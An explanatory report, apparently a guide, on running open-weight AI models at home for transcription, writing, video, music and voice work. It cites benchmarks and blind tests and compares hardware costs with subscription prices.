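Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time. One half of the network turns the sound into numbers, and the other half generates text from them one word-piece at a time, as a text model does. The largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 3 GB at 16 bits each, so it fits on almost any recent computer.

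Researchers measure transcripts by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, run a public comparison of 86 transcription systems, 74 of them open. These were the error rates on 27 March 2026, in per cent:

| System | Open? | Short English clips | Long English recordings | German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese |
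|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | No | 5.83 | 7.32 | 2.67 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | No | 6.21 | 8.34 | 3.23 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Yes | 5.42 | 9.73 | 3.83 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | Yes | 6.32 | 10.7 | 4.81 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Yes | 7.44 | 11.2 | 4.81 |

On clips of up to 30 seconds, an open model had the lowest error rate. On long recordings, the four best systems were all paid services. Srivastav and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the companies may have trained their systems further on such recordings.

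The results for long recordings are more relevant to a journalist, because those recordings include interviews and talks. In an hour of conversation, roughly 9,000 words, the ElevenLabs transcript would have about 660 errors and the Whisper transcript about 1,000. Many of these would be harmless, but a misheard surname counts the same as a misheard "the". The comparison ignores punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um", so a transcript may need more tidying than its error rate suggests. The low error rates for other languages come from recordings of people reading sentences aloud, and a German interview in a café would have a higher one.

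Whisper is no longer the obvious choice for transcription, because Parakeet, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, transcribed long recordings nearly fifteen times as fast as Whisper Large v3 on the same data-centre card, with slightly fewer errors. But Parakeet covers 25 languages to Whisper's 99. Whisper is also easier to get, since the free audio and video program ffmpeg now includes it and can use it to generate captions.

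### Searching, summarising, copy-editing and translating

Doctorow needed only an ordinary text search because the wording was memorable. A writer who remembers just the gist of a note can use an embedding model, a small model that turns a passage into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search program compares the question's list with each note's list and shows the closest matches. At four bytes per number, the lists for 10,000 notes take up about 40 MB, and the notes never leave the computer.

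Summarising works best on a text that fits easily within what the model can read at once, such as an interview or one chapter. For a whole book, the usual method is to summarise each chapter and then summarise the summaries. This loses connections across chapters. If the summary of chapter 3 omits a borrowed knife, the final summary can't connect it to the murder in chapter 30.

In copy-editing, a model asked to "correct this chapter" may also reword sentences the writer wanted to keep. Asking for a list of errors with suggested corrections avoids this and is faster. A laptop that generates 25 word-pieces a second needs about four and a half minutes to retype a 5,000-word chapter, but under a minute to list 40 short corrections.

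A local model can also make a rough translation of a letter or a source that the writer isn't allowed to upload. But the writer often can't read the original, so errors are harder to catch than in a transcript. Literary translation is more like drafting, because the translator has to find a voice for the text.

### Drafting from a brief

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, tested six open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, all quantized to 4 bits and run locally. They used 160 short-story briefs in six genres. One was for a story about an android maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. The story had to address the reader as "you", include the phrase "cold silicon dawn", reveal that she is an android, and end with her opening a room full of sleeping children.

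Each model wrote each story twice, once from the whole brief and once from the same brief split across five to nine messages. In the split version, the model wrote a new draft after each message and had to fit every new requirement into the story so far. The researchers scored only the final draft. The experiment produced 960 pairs of stories.

Two proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, did most of the scoring without being told which model had written a story or how it had received the brief. They checked each requirement and rated the story from 1 to 5 on structure and four other qualities. The main measure combines requirements and structure:

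score = share of requirements met × (structure rating − 1) ÷ 4

A story must both meet its requirements and be well structured to score highly. One that meets 90 per cent of its requirements but gets a 3 for structure scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

| Model | Parameters | Whole brief | Piece by piece | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 0.647 | 0.568 | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 0.546 | 0.392 | 72% |
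| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 billion | 0.512 | 0.384 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.488 | 0.366 | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 0.408 | 0.227 | 56% |
| Granite 4 H Tiny | 7 billion | 0.325 | 0.148 | 45% |

On average the models kept 71 per cent of their score. They met 85 per cent of requirements when they got the whole brief at once and 74 per cent when it came in pieces. The structure rating fell from 3.23 to 2.76, and it fell even in the 180 pairs where both stories met the same share of requirements. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model with the full brief can plan the story around it, while a model that has already written half a story has to fit each new requirement into it. They didn't test this explanation.

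Three volunteers then read 50 of the pairs without knowing which story was which. By their average ratings, the story from the whole brief had the better structure in 35 pairs and the worse structure in 10. The readers gave a story the same structure rating only about a third of the time, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating.

Writers are therefore better off putting everything into one message. If the brief changes halfway through, starting a new session with the complete new brief should work better than sending a string of corrections. The same may be true of paid systems. Singh and colleagues didn't test any, but they cite earlier research that found a similar decline on tasks with checkable answers.

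### Bigger models and better stories

In the October 2025 creativity benchmark by He and colleagues, proprietary models won the picture tasks, but Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B came first on text. It scored 58.3 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini with 57.7. That score averages trivia questions, programming, storytelling and practical ideas, so half of it has little to do with fiction, but Qwen3-235B also led on storytelling alone. At 4 bits, the model takes up about 118 GB, which almost fills the memory of even a 128 GB desktop.

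A strong AI model rated each story for coherence, originality and surprise. The trivia column shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters | Storytelling | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 48.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 8 billion | 65.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 52.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 27 billion | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 48.8 | 66.7 |
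| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 32 billion | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 47.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 235 billion | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | Proprietary | 77.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | Proprietary | 71.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 55.4 | 89.0 |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote slightly worse stories than the 7-billion-parameter one. The reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did much better than ordinary models of the same size, but they are slower. A laptop that generates 25 word-pieces a second spends two minutes on 3,000 word-pieces of working before the story begins. A prompt that explicitly asked for originality and surprise also raised the story scores of every model that He and colleagues tried it on.

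These story scores come entirely from an AI judge. In the study by Singh and colleagues, AI ratings of structure matched the readers' average ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.63), but ratings of originality matched less well (0.44). When another AI judge picked the better of two stories, it agreed with a human reader in only 40 per cent of 30 pairs. The benchmark is therefore decent evidence that model size isn't the only factor in story quality, but it is a weak guide to which model writes the most original story.

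Some of the sameness in AI fiction comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared 1,389 very short stories by open models at different stages of training and found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. Developers of many open-weight models also publish the version from before post-training, which makers of proprietary systems seldom do. This version follows instructions poorly, but a writer can give it a page of prose and let it continue.

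### What readers prefer in blind tests

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most careful blind test of AI imitations of individual authors. For the study, 28 hired writers from leading American creative-writing (MFA) programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages from each author. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

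*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the trained writers, by majority vote, chose the human passage for quality in 82.7 per cent of comparisons. The general readers preferred the AI's writing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors. The trained writers, who had earlier favoured the human passages, now preferred the AI's by majority vote in 62 per cent of comparisons. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that trained writers judged the fine-tuned AI more faithful to the author's style than the human imitator 74 per cent of the time, and general readers 80 per cent. The fine-tuned models used fewer clichés, and an AI detector that had caught 97 per cent of the earlier AI passages caught only 3 per cent of the new ones.

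The human competitors were imitating someone else for $75 a passage, so the test doesn't show that readers prefer the AI's writing to Han Kang's own. It included only 30 passages from fine-tuned models, one per author, and none was longer than about a page and a half. The result also doesn't carry over directly to a home computer, because the fine-tuning ran on OpenAI's servers. The researchers tried Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 at the prompting stage and dropped it because it followed long instructions badly.

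A New York Times quiz reached more people but is weaker evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took it and 54 per cent preferred the AI's passages. A personal blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), notes that Claude also chose the human passages, and that some of them weren't especially good.

*Beyond Poetry* (2026) compared open and proprietary models at writing the maqama, a classical Arabic tale in rhymed prose. Two expert readers of Arabic judged pairs of texts. GPT-5.4-mini won every comparison, and GPT-4o beat every open model it faced. Among the open models, ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic, beat Llama in 85 per cent of comparisons and Qwen in 77 per cent, probably because of its training in the language. Several open models repeated themselves, and some invented quotations from the Qur'an.

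### Training a small model on your own prose

A novelist can apply the method of Chakrabarty and colleagues to their own books at home. The researchers cut each book into passages of 250 to 650 words and had a model describe what happens in each one. They then trained GPT-4o to recreate each passage from its description, so that it learned how the author would write a given scene. Three novels of 80,000 words, cut into 400-word passages, would give 600 examples. A local model can write the descriptions, and the training can produce a LoRA file like an illustrator's. Among the study's 30 authors, those with more training text did not get better imitations.

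The evidence for small models comes mostly from software and AI judges, and it is less encouraging. *SeenRef* (Jung and An, 2026) trained a LoRA file for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, at 4 bits, on up to eight short texts by each of 294 Korean Wikipedia contributors. Each model then rebuilt another comment by the same person from a list of the comment's contents, and software measured how closely the result matched that person's writing. The trained models matched the author more closely than either the untrained model or one trained on someone else's writing.

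The size of the improvement depends on the comparison text. On the Korean scoring program, the imitation scored 0.32 points below the author's own comment when the program compared both with a text from the training set, and 0.70 points below when it compared them with texts the model had never seen. A writer who trains a personal model should therefore hold back a few pieces and compare the output only with those. Training for too long can also make a model repeat its training text, so a novelist could end up publishing their own old sentences. When Jung and An gave the standard models the content lists from their training, 95.5 per cent of the outputs repeated a long stretch of the original text. The figure was 1.7 per cent when the models were trained with only two passes through the examples.

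Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, tried to make AI-edited text sound like its author again. Chakravorty collected 487 paragraphs from about 36 scientific papers, some of them co-written, and used 414 for training and 73 for testing. Three small local models paraphrased each paragraph, and four Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. All of this ran on one laptop with a professional graphics card. The overall scores were almost identical at every model size, between 0.689 and 0.695 out of 1.

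But the rewrites recovered little of the author's style, although they did remove some signs of AI editing. A program trained to tell Chakravorty's paragraphs from AI paraphrases put the chance that Chakravorty had written the rewrites at only 51 to 53 per cent. Five AI judges rated the rewrites 22 per cent less AI-like than the input text. Papers with several authors may not have one consistent voice to restore.

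Small models can also get worse with fine-tuning. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a first-person account of building a communication aid from the author's conversations. Google's small Gemma 3 produced much less coherent sentences after fine-tuning. The author chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini instead because it best captured the author's way of speaking across languages.

Prompting a leading paid model doesn't reliably reproduce a writer's voice either. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested how closely several models could imitate 100 review writers. Claude came close for only some of them. Gemini 3 Pro came closest overall, but the paper cautions that it may have done so by reusing phrases from the writing samples.

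### How far home models are behind

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months before. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, correctly answered 74 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

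The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the leaders. Epoch AI first put their lag at three months, measured on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it found that the lag had averaged four months since January, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening since October 2025. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government evaluator, also found open models falling further behind. Few writers could run these models at home. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest, has roughly a trillion parameters and takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits.

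In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two open models that can run on a MacBook after quantisation, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. On multi-step tasks, Qwen scored 55 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Gemma scored 23 per cent and GPT-5 at its low setting scored 18. The laptop models therefore beat the eight-month-old GPT-5 on some tests, but only at settings that limit how long GPT-5 works on a question. At full effort, GPT-5 must have done better against them. In December 2026, the best new model for a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, Qwen4-35B-A3B, was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Artificial Analysis's general index.

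### What a home model still does worse

Long manuscripts are difficult mainly because the working memory a model needs grows with the text. Alibaba advertises a capacity of a million word-pieces for Qwen4-35B-A3B, but if it uses memory at the same rate as the previous version, that much text would take up about 80 GB. Reading is also slow. If the speeds quoted earlier held for a whole novel, the 12 GB RTX 3060 would take five or six minutes to start answering, and the old $60 card about half an hour. Singh and colleagues gave their models room for 16,384 word-pieces, roughly 12,000 English words, and even a conversation about one short story sometimes ran out of space.

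Small models also get more facts wrong. In the trivia column of the table above, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered about 60 per cent correctly, while GPT-4o answered 89 per cent. Unlike the story scores, the trivia scores mostly rose with size, because a model without access to documents can only draw on what its weights store, and a small model can store less. These figures are from 2025, and newer small models may do better. Doctorow mentions a case where such errors reached print, a 2025 summer reading guide from the publisher Hearst that was full of books a chatbot had invented. A writer can reduce the risk by pasting in the source and asking about it, so that the model doesn't have to answer from memory.

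Multi-step research is the third weak point, although small models have improved quickly here. Gemma 4 31B completed only 36 per cent of a set of hard command-line tasks for Artificial Analysis, though GPT-5 at its low setting completed 27 per cent. Errors accumulate over a long task, so a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. Open models of any size may also trail further in demanding technical work than the general figure of four months suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that they are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A writer researching an article at home is safer giving the model one step at a time and checking each result before going on.

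## What can local models do for film-makers and musicians?

A gaming graphics card from 2021 can make video at home, but it takes four or five minutes to produce five seconds of low-resolution footage. Music takes far less computing, and a better card from the same period can make a whole song in ten seconds.

### Why video is so much heavier than a still

MiniMax H3, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in August 2026, is the strongest open-weight video model that people run at home. At 1,344 by 768 pixels, each frame contains about 3.1 million numbers, roughly as many as a Stable Diffusion XL picture. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, or about 372 million numbers.

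The model has to remove noise from all 120 frames together and compare each part of the clip with every other part. If it made each frame separately, a character's face and coat would change from one frame to the next.

Compression makes this possible. According to MiniMax, H3's autoencoder shrinks each frame 16 times in both directions and merges every four frames into one time step. Each cell of the resulting grid holds 24 numbers, so the clip shrinks 128-fold, to about 2.9 million numbers. The network then groups the cells into larger blocks, 1,008 for each time step:

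comparisons per layer = (blocks per time step × time steps)²

A still has one time step and needs about a million comparisons, and the five-second clip has 30 time steps and needs 914 million. A 15-second clip needs 8.2 billion, nine times as many for three times the length. MiniMax trained H3 to skip some of the comparisons, but left the code for this out of the first release.

Sound adds little to the computation. H3 compresses each stereo channel to 40 units a second, so the two channels of the five-second clip come to 400 units, compared with 30,240 blocks for the picture.

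### Fitting the model on a home card

H3's video generator has 33 billion parameters, and a separate 32-billion-parameter language model interprets the prompt. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, lists the full set of files at 123.6 GB and the smallest working set at 42.5 GB. Much of the reduction comes from quantisation. Also, about 13 billion of the generator's weights are used in a calculation that a program can do once and save the result of, so a home user needs to load only about 20 billion.

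A 12 GB card still can't hold 42.5 GB, so the program keeps most of the model in ordinary memory. Once the language model has processed the prompt, the program removes it from the card and copies the generator's layers over a few at a time as it needs them. If the connection to the card carries 20 GB a second, copying 21 GB of weights takes about a second, while one round of noise removal can take half a minute. Loremotion's *The Best GPUs for Running Open-Source AI Video Models in 2026*, a small blog's buying guide, estimates that this copying adds 10 to 25 per cent to the total time.

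The other large saving comes from making fewer predictions. MiniMax trained the released version to make one per round instead of the usual two, and volunteers have published LoRA files that cut the number of rounds to eight or four.

Rob and Rolland (2026) announced in *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI* that the model "can run locally on a 3060", a graphics card whose most common version has 12 GB of memory. They write for the company behind ComfyUI, but users have confirmed the claim at low resolution.

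| Graphics card | Model | Clip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, 12 GB | H3, 8 rounds | 5 seconds, 864 × 480 | 4.5 minutes |
| Laptop RTX 5090, 24 GB | H3, ordinary ComfyUI set-up | 480p, length not given | About 5.5 minutes |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | LTX-2.3, quantised and partly in ordinary memory | 5 seconds, 720p | 72 seconds |

The first of these times comes from a hobbyist's post on Hugging Face, *MiniMax H3 video vae int8 convrot and 8-step Turbo LoRA*, and the second from Notebookcheck's *ComfyUI with MiniMax H3* (2026). The hobbyist used a speed-up file and Notebookcheck's clip may have been longer, so the older card may not be nearly as fast as these two times suggest. The third is Loremotion's figure for LTX-2.3, an open model from the Israeli company Lightricks. In the same test, LTX-2.3 ran out of memory on the RTX 3060.

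Early users of H3 also had trouble with distorted sound. *MiniMax H3 Audio Fix and 4 step Turbo LoRA*, another Hugging Face post, attributes the fix to ComfyUI updates and a different sampler. Its author had remade several scenes because of the distortion.

### What the open video models accept and produce

H3 comes in two versions. One works from a prompt alone, or from a picture of the first frame, the last frame or both. The other accepts up to 12 reference files, with at most nine pictures, three video clips and three sound clips. A film-maker could supply a photograph of an actor, a phone video of the camera movement and a recording of the voice, and explain in the prompt how they fit together. The model makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with dialogue in 11 languages. The sound is 32 kHz stereo, which is fine for a rough cut but below the 48 kHz that film and television normally use.

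The downloadable model makes 768p video, although MiniMax and ComfyUI advertise up to 2K. The last stage, in which H3 remakes the clip at the higher resolution, runs on MiniMax's own servers. So does the system that expands a short request into a detailed script, which MiniMax calls critical to the quality of the result. The company published a guide for people who want to write such scripts themselves. One example describes a starship captain at a window, gives the exact time of the cut to a close-up, and describes the engine noise and the orchestral score in separate paragraphs.

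MiniMax says in *Any License Question Ask here!* that people in the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US must also apply for a licence before they use the weights.

Other open models have different strengths. Pika's version of H3 makes a clip in six rounds, at 480p or 768p, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). Lightricks' newer LTX-2.5 can make several connected shots in one run and edit real footage. gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026) reports that it also exports EXR, a file format that visual-effects artists use because it keeps detail in very bright and dark areas. These features suit it better to a studio's existing process, though viewers like its pictures less.

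The largest open models may soon be far too big for a home computer. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reports that MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, makes a 30-second clip at 1080p in one run and came first in an image-to-video ranking. Sand.ai plans to release the weights, but the model has 480 billion parameters, which would take up 240 GB even if stored at 4 bits each.

### How open video models do in blind votes

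Open video models gained quickly on proprietary ones in 2026. On Arena's text-to-video list of 6 March, the best open model had 1,179 points and Google's leading model had 1,381, a gap at which voters would choose Google's clip 76 per cent of the time. By 1 December, Arena (2026) ranked the open model H3 11th with 1,456 points, against 1,541 for Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. At that gap, voters would choose Google's clip 62 per cent of the time. H3 was well ahead of OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's older Veo 3.1.

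The gap almost disappears when the model starts from a picture. H3 came third on Arena's image-to-video list, 15 points behind the leader, so viewers would choose the leader's clip only 52 per cent of the time. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which uses a separate group of voters, H3 at 768p had 1,140 points and two paid models had 1,138 each, a difference well within the margin of error. A film-maker who draws or photographs the opening frame therefore loses little quality by choosing the open model.

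Other open models are weaker than H3. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* scores H3 at 1,159, Pika's version at 1,124 and LTX-2.5 at about 939. At those scores, viewers would prefer H3 to LTX-2.5 in 78 per cent of comparisons.

These results probably overstate how well H3 would perform for a home user. Both sites list a price per clip or per minute for H3, which suggests that they used a paid service that included MiniMax's script-writing system. They did not test a 480p clip made in eight rounds on an old graphics card.

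Refusals can also affect a ranking. H3 came first among Chinese models in SuperCLUE's October test of image-to-video models, with 71.46 points. Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, included for comparison, got 67.38. But 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) explains that Gemini and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored zero on tasks they could not complete because of limits on clip length, content or showing real people. The zeros are weak evidence of picture quality, but they matter to a film-maker whose scene a paid service would refuse.

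### From clips to a film

Notebookcheck's reviewer used H3 to make a home film about a spaceship built from toy bricks. To keep the ship looking the same in every scene, he took screenshots of its front and back from the first clip and used them as references for later clips. ChatGPT wrote the detailed prompts. The reviewer and his son liked the results much better than those from the free versions of Kling and Seedance, but H3 had no Full HD option in their set-up, so they would have needed a separate program to enlarge the picture.

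Professional use is harder to measure. Comfy's home page lists Amazon Studios and the visual-effects company Pixomondo among its clients, but gives no details about which shots they make with ComfyUI or whether they use open models. One published example of a finished shot is a collapsing building in Netflix's series *El Eternauta*. In 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that AI tools had completed the sequence ten times faster than conventional effects would have. The shot was brief and had no dialogue, so it avoided the hardest problem, which is keeping an actor's face and performance consistent.

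The share of usable clips matters as much as the speed:

computing time per finished second = time per generated second ÷ share of footage used

The RTX 3060 in the table takes 54 seconds to generate one second of video. If the film-maker keeps a tenth of the footage, each finished second takes nine minutes, and a one-minute film takes nine hours. Film-makers may keep far less. Patrick Cederberg of the Toronto studio shy kids, which made the short film *Air Head* with an early version of OpenAI's Sora in 2024, guessed that the team had generated 300 times as much footage as it used. At that rate, the RTX 3060 would need four and a half hours for each finished second. Newer models follow instructions better, but 光锥智能's *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026), a November test of four paid models, still describes faces that change between shots and garbled writing on signs.

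Local video is most practical for storyboards, pitches, animated illustrations and short effects shots. For a longer sequence, a film-maker can test ideas at 480p overnight and remake only the chosen shots on a rented or paid system.

### Tools that work on a musician's own recording

Many musicians will get more use from models that edit recordings than from models that write songs. The best-established of these editing models are stem separators, which split a finished mix into parts such as vocals and drums. A band can use one to remix an old rehearsal tape or to make a backing track without the singer.

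Demucs, an open model from Meta, separates a song into vocals, drums, bass and everything else. Researchers measure the result by comparing it with the original studio tracks:

signal-to-distortion ratio = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the true part ÷ energy of the error)

The 2022 version of Demucs scored about 9 decibels on a standard set of test songs, meaning the true instrument or vocal part had about eight times as much energy as the error. A listener may still notice some cymbal in the vocal track, especially when the vocals play alone. Demucs needs about 3 GB of graphics memory. It also runs without a graphics card, taking about one and a half times the length of the song. Newer separators based on ByteDance's BS-RoFormer design score higher, and volunteers have trained open versions.

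Voice conversion changes who seems to be singing but keeps the melody, timing and phrasing of the performance. RVC, a free program, learns a voice from about ten minutes of clean recordings. A songwriter can sing a guide vocal and convert it into the voice of a consenting singer, or sing all the backing harmonies and give each a different voice. Because the model copies the performance, an out-of-tune guide vocal usually stays out of tune.

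### Models that make a whole song

Song generators produce the melody, arrangement and performance from a text description and optional lyrics. They can run on a modest computer mainly because raw sound is much smaller than video. A four-minute stereo song at 48 kHz contains 23 million numbers, about a sixteenth as many as the five-second video clip.

ACE-Step 1.5, released in early 2026, is one of the most practical music models for home use. A language model plans the tempo, key and structure, then a diffusion model generates the audio in a few steps. Junmin Gong and colleagues, who developed it, report that it runs in under 4 GB of graphics memory and makes a full song in under ten seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card. It can also remake one section of a recording, produce a cover version or add accompaniment to a vocal. Musicians can adapt it to their own style by training a small add-on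 file, called a LoRA, on a few of their songs.

| Model | Parameters | Longest piece | Speed or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step 1.5 | About 2 billion, plus a planning model of 0.6 to 4 billion | 10 minutes | A song in under 10 seconds on an RTX 3090 |
| YuE | 7 billion, plus a second model of 1 billion | 5 minutes | 30 seconds of music in about 6 minutes on an RTX 4090 |
| Stable Audio Open | About 1.1 billion | 47 seconds | Generator takes about 2 GB at 16 bits |

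Gong and colleagues place ACE-Step's quality between versions 4.5 and 5 of Suno, the best-known paid song generator. They rely largely on automatic scores, which are a poor substitute for human listeners. YuE's developers ran a blind listening test in early 2025 with 40 people, including seven trained musicians. YuE did about as well as Udio, another paid service, but worse than Suno's version 4. The listeners were researchers, and both Suno and the open models have improved since, so the test is only weak evidence about the current gap.

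Stable Audio Open, from Stability AI, can help musicians and film-makers make drum loops, room noise and sound effects. It is less useful for whole songs, because it can't generate convincing vocals and its clips are shorter than most songs.

### Cloned voices and dubbing

Voice cloning lets a text-to-speech model read new lines in a particular person's voice. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, from January 2026, can clone a voice from three seconds of recorded speech and covers ten languages. Its larger version has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up 3.4 GB at 16 bits each. Chatterbox, a 2025 open model from Resemble AI, is smaller. In a blind test that Resemble commissioned, about 64 per cent of listeners preferred it to the paid service ElevenLabs. The company had an interest in the result, and short test clips don't show whether a voice stays convincing through an hour of narration.

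Dubbing a film at home takes several of these tools. Whisper transcribes the dialogue, a text model translates it, and a voice model generates the translated speech in a cloned voice. Someone who speaks the target language should check the translation before the voice model records it, and an editor then has to shorten lines that no longer fit the shot.

Matching lips to speech is a separate task. LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6, from the Chinese company Meituan, generates video of a talking character from a voice recording and a picture, and the video can run for more than ten minutes. Its main files total about 23 GB at 8 bits. In the developer's own test, which collected 33,051 votes on six systems, LongCat came second to OmniHuman-2.0 and ahead of the paid services HeyGen and Kling Avatar 2.0, according to Local Model Watch's *「LongCat-Video-Avatar」音声駆動型の動画生成モデル* (2026). LongCat suits animated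 characters and presenters. For an actor in an existing shot, a film-maker needs a model that repaints only the mouth, such as ByteDance's open LatentSync. LatentSync 1.6 needs about 18 GB of graphics memory and works on a face area of 512 by 512 pixels, so a close-up on a cinema screen would look soft around the mouth.

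## What does it cost to run models at home instead of paying for a service?

Open-weight models are usually free to download, so the expenses of running them at home are the computer and its electricity. Setting them up also takes time. A paid service charges a monthly fee or a small sum per picture, word or second of video, and runs on an ordinary laptop. For most people who would have to buy a graphics card, the service is now cheaper, because card prices rose steeply in 2026. Local models make more financial sense for people who already own a suitable machine or who spend hundreds of dollars a month on services.

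### Graphics cards and high-memory desktops

In August 2026, TechSpot (2026) looked for the cheapest new card of each type in stock in ten countries. These were the US prices:

| Card | Graphics memory | Launch price | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $379 | $500 |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $730 |
| AMD RX 9060 XT | 16 GB | $349 | $460 |
| AMD RX 9070 | 16 GB | $549 | $630 |
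| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,550 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,900 |

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti differ only in memory. The extra 8 GB cost $50 at launch and $230 in August. AMD's 16 GB cards are cheaper, but developers usually write image and video software for Nvidia cards first, so an AMD owner may need more time to get a new model working.

Most buyers pay more than the lowest price. Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) gives a median of $805 for the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti in August, up from $570 in June. Prices kept rising, and by the end of October cards cost 35 per cent more than three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). If the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti followed the average, it had reached about $850.

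Prices for the top cards rose further. The RTX 5080 reached $2,000 on 29 October (Stockton 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). The RTX 5090 then disappeared from American online shops, and third-party sellers asked as much as $9,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). The price of a used RTX 5080 also rose, by 27 per cent over six weeks of tracking (Murtaza 2026, *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*).

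The cause is a shortage of memory chips. AI data centres need huge quantities of them, and the market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take up about half of the world's capacity. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that the average price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 47 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while the price of flash memory, which stores files, rose 63 per cent.

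The average PC price also rose by about 20 per cent over the first three quarters of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese news report on IDC's December figures. IDC expects fourth-quarter prices to be 34.8 per cent higher than a year earlier. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC forecasts a further 15.7 per cent rise in 2027, with no relief until the second half of 2028. Even then, manufacturers are likely to supply AI and server customers first.

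Desktops with 128 GB of shared memory, which can hold much larger text models, are especially exposed to the shortage. In 2025, Framework's version started at $1,999 and Nvidia's DGX Spark cost $3,999. If both had risen by IDC's fourth-quarter average, they would now cost about $2,700 and $5,400. These estimates are probably too low, because memory makes up an unusually large part of what these machines cost to build.

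A writer can start more cheaply, because a laptop with 16 GB of memory can run a text model of around 4 billion parameters. IDC advises people who need a laptop to buy one this holiday season, when some with that much memory still sell for under $500.

### Subscriptions, credits and charges per picture

The main creative services had these monthly list prices in the US in late 2025. Companies change their plans often, so current prices may differ.

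| Service | Used for | Cheapest paid plan | Dearer plan for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Text and pictures | $20 | $200 |
| Midjourney | Pictures | $10 | $120 |
| Runway | Video | $15 | $95 |
| Suno | Music | $10 | $30 |
| ElevenLabs | Voices | $5 | $99 |

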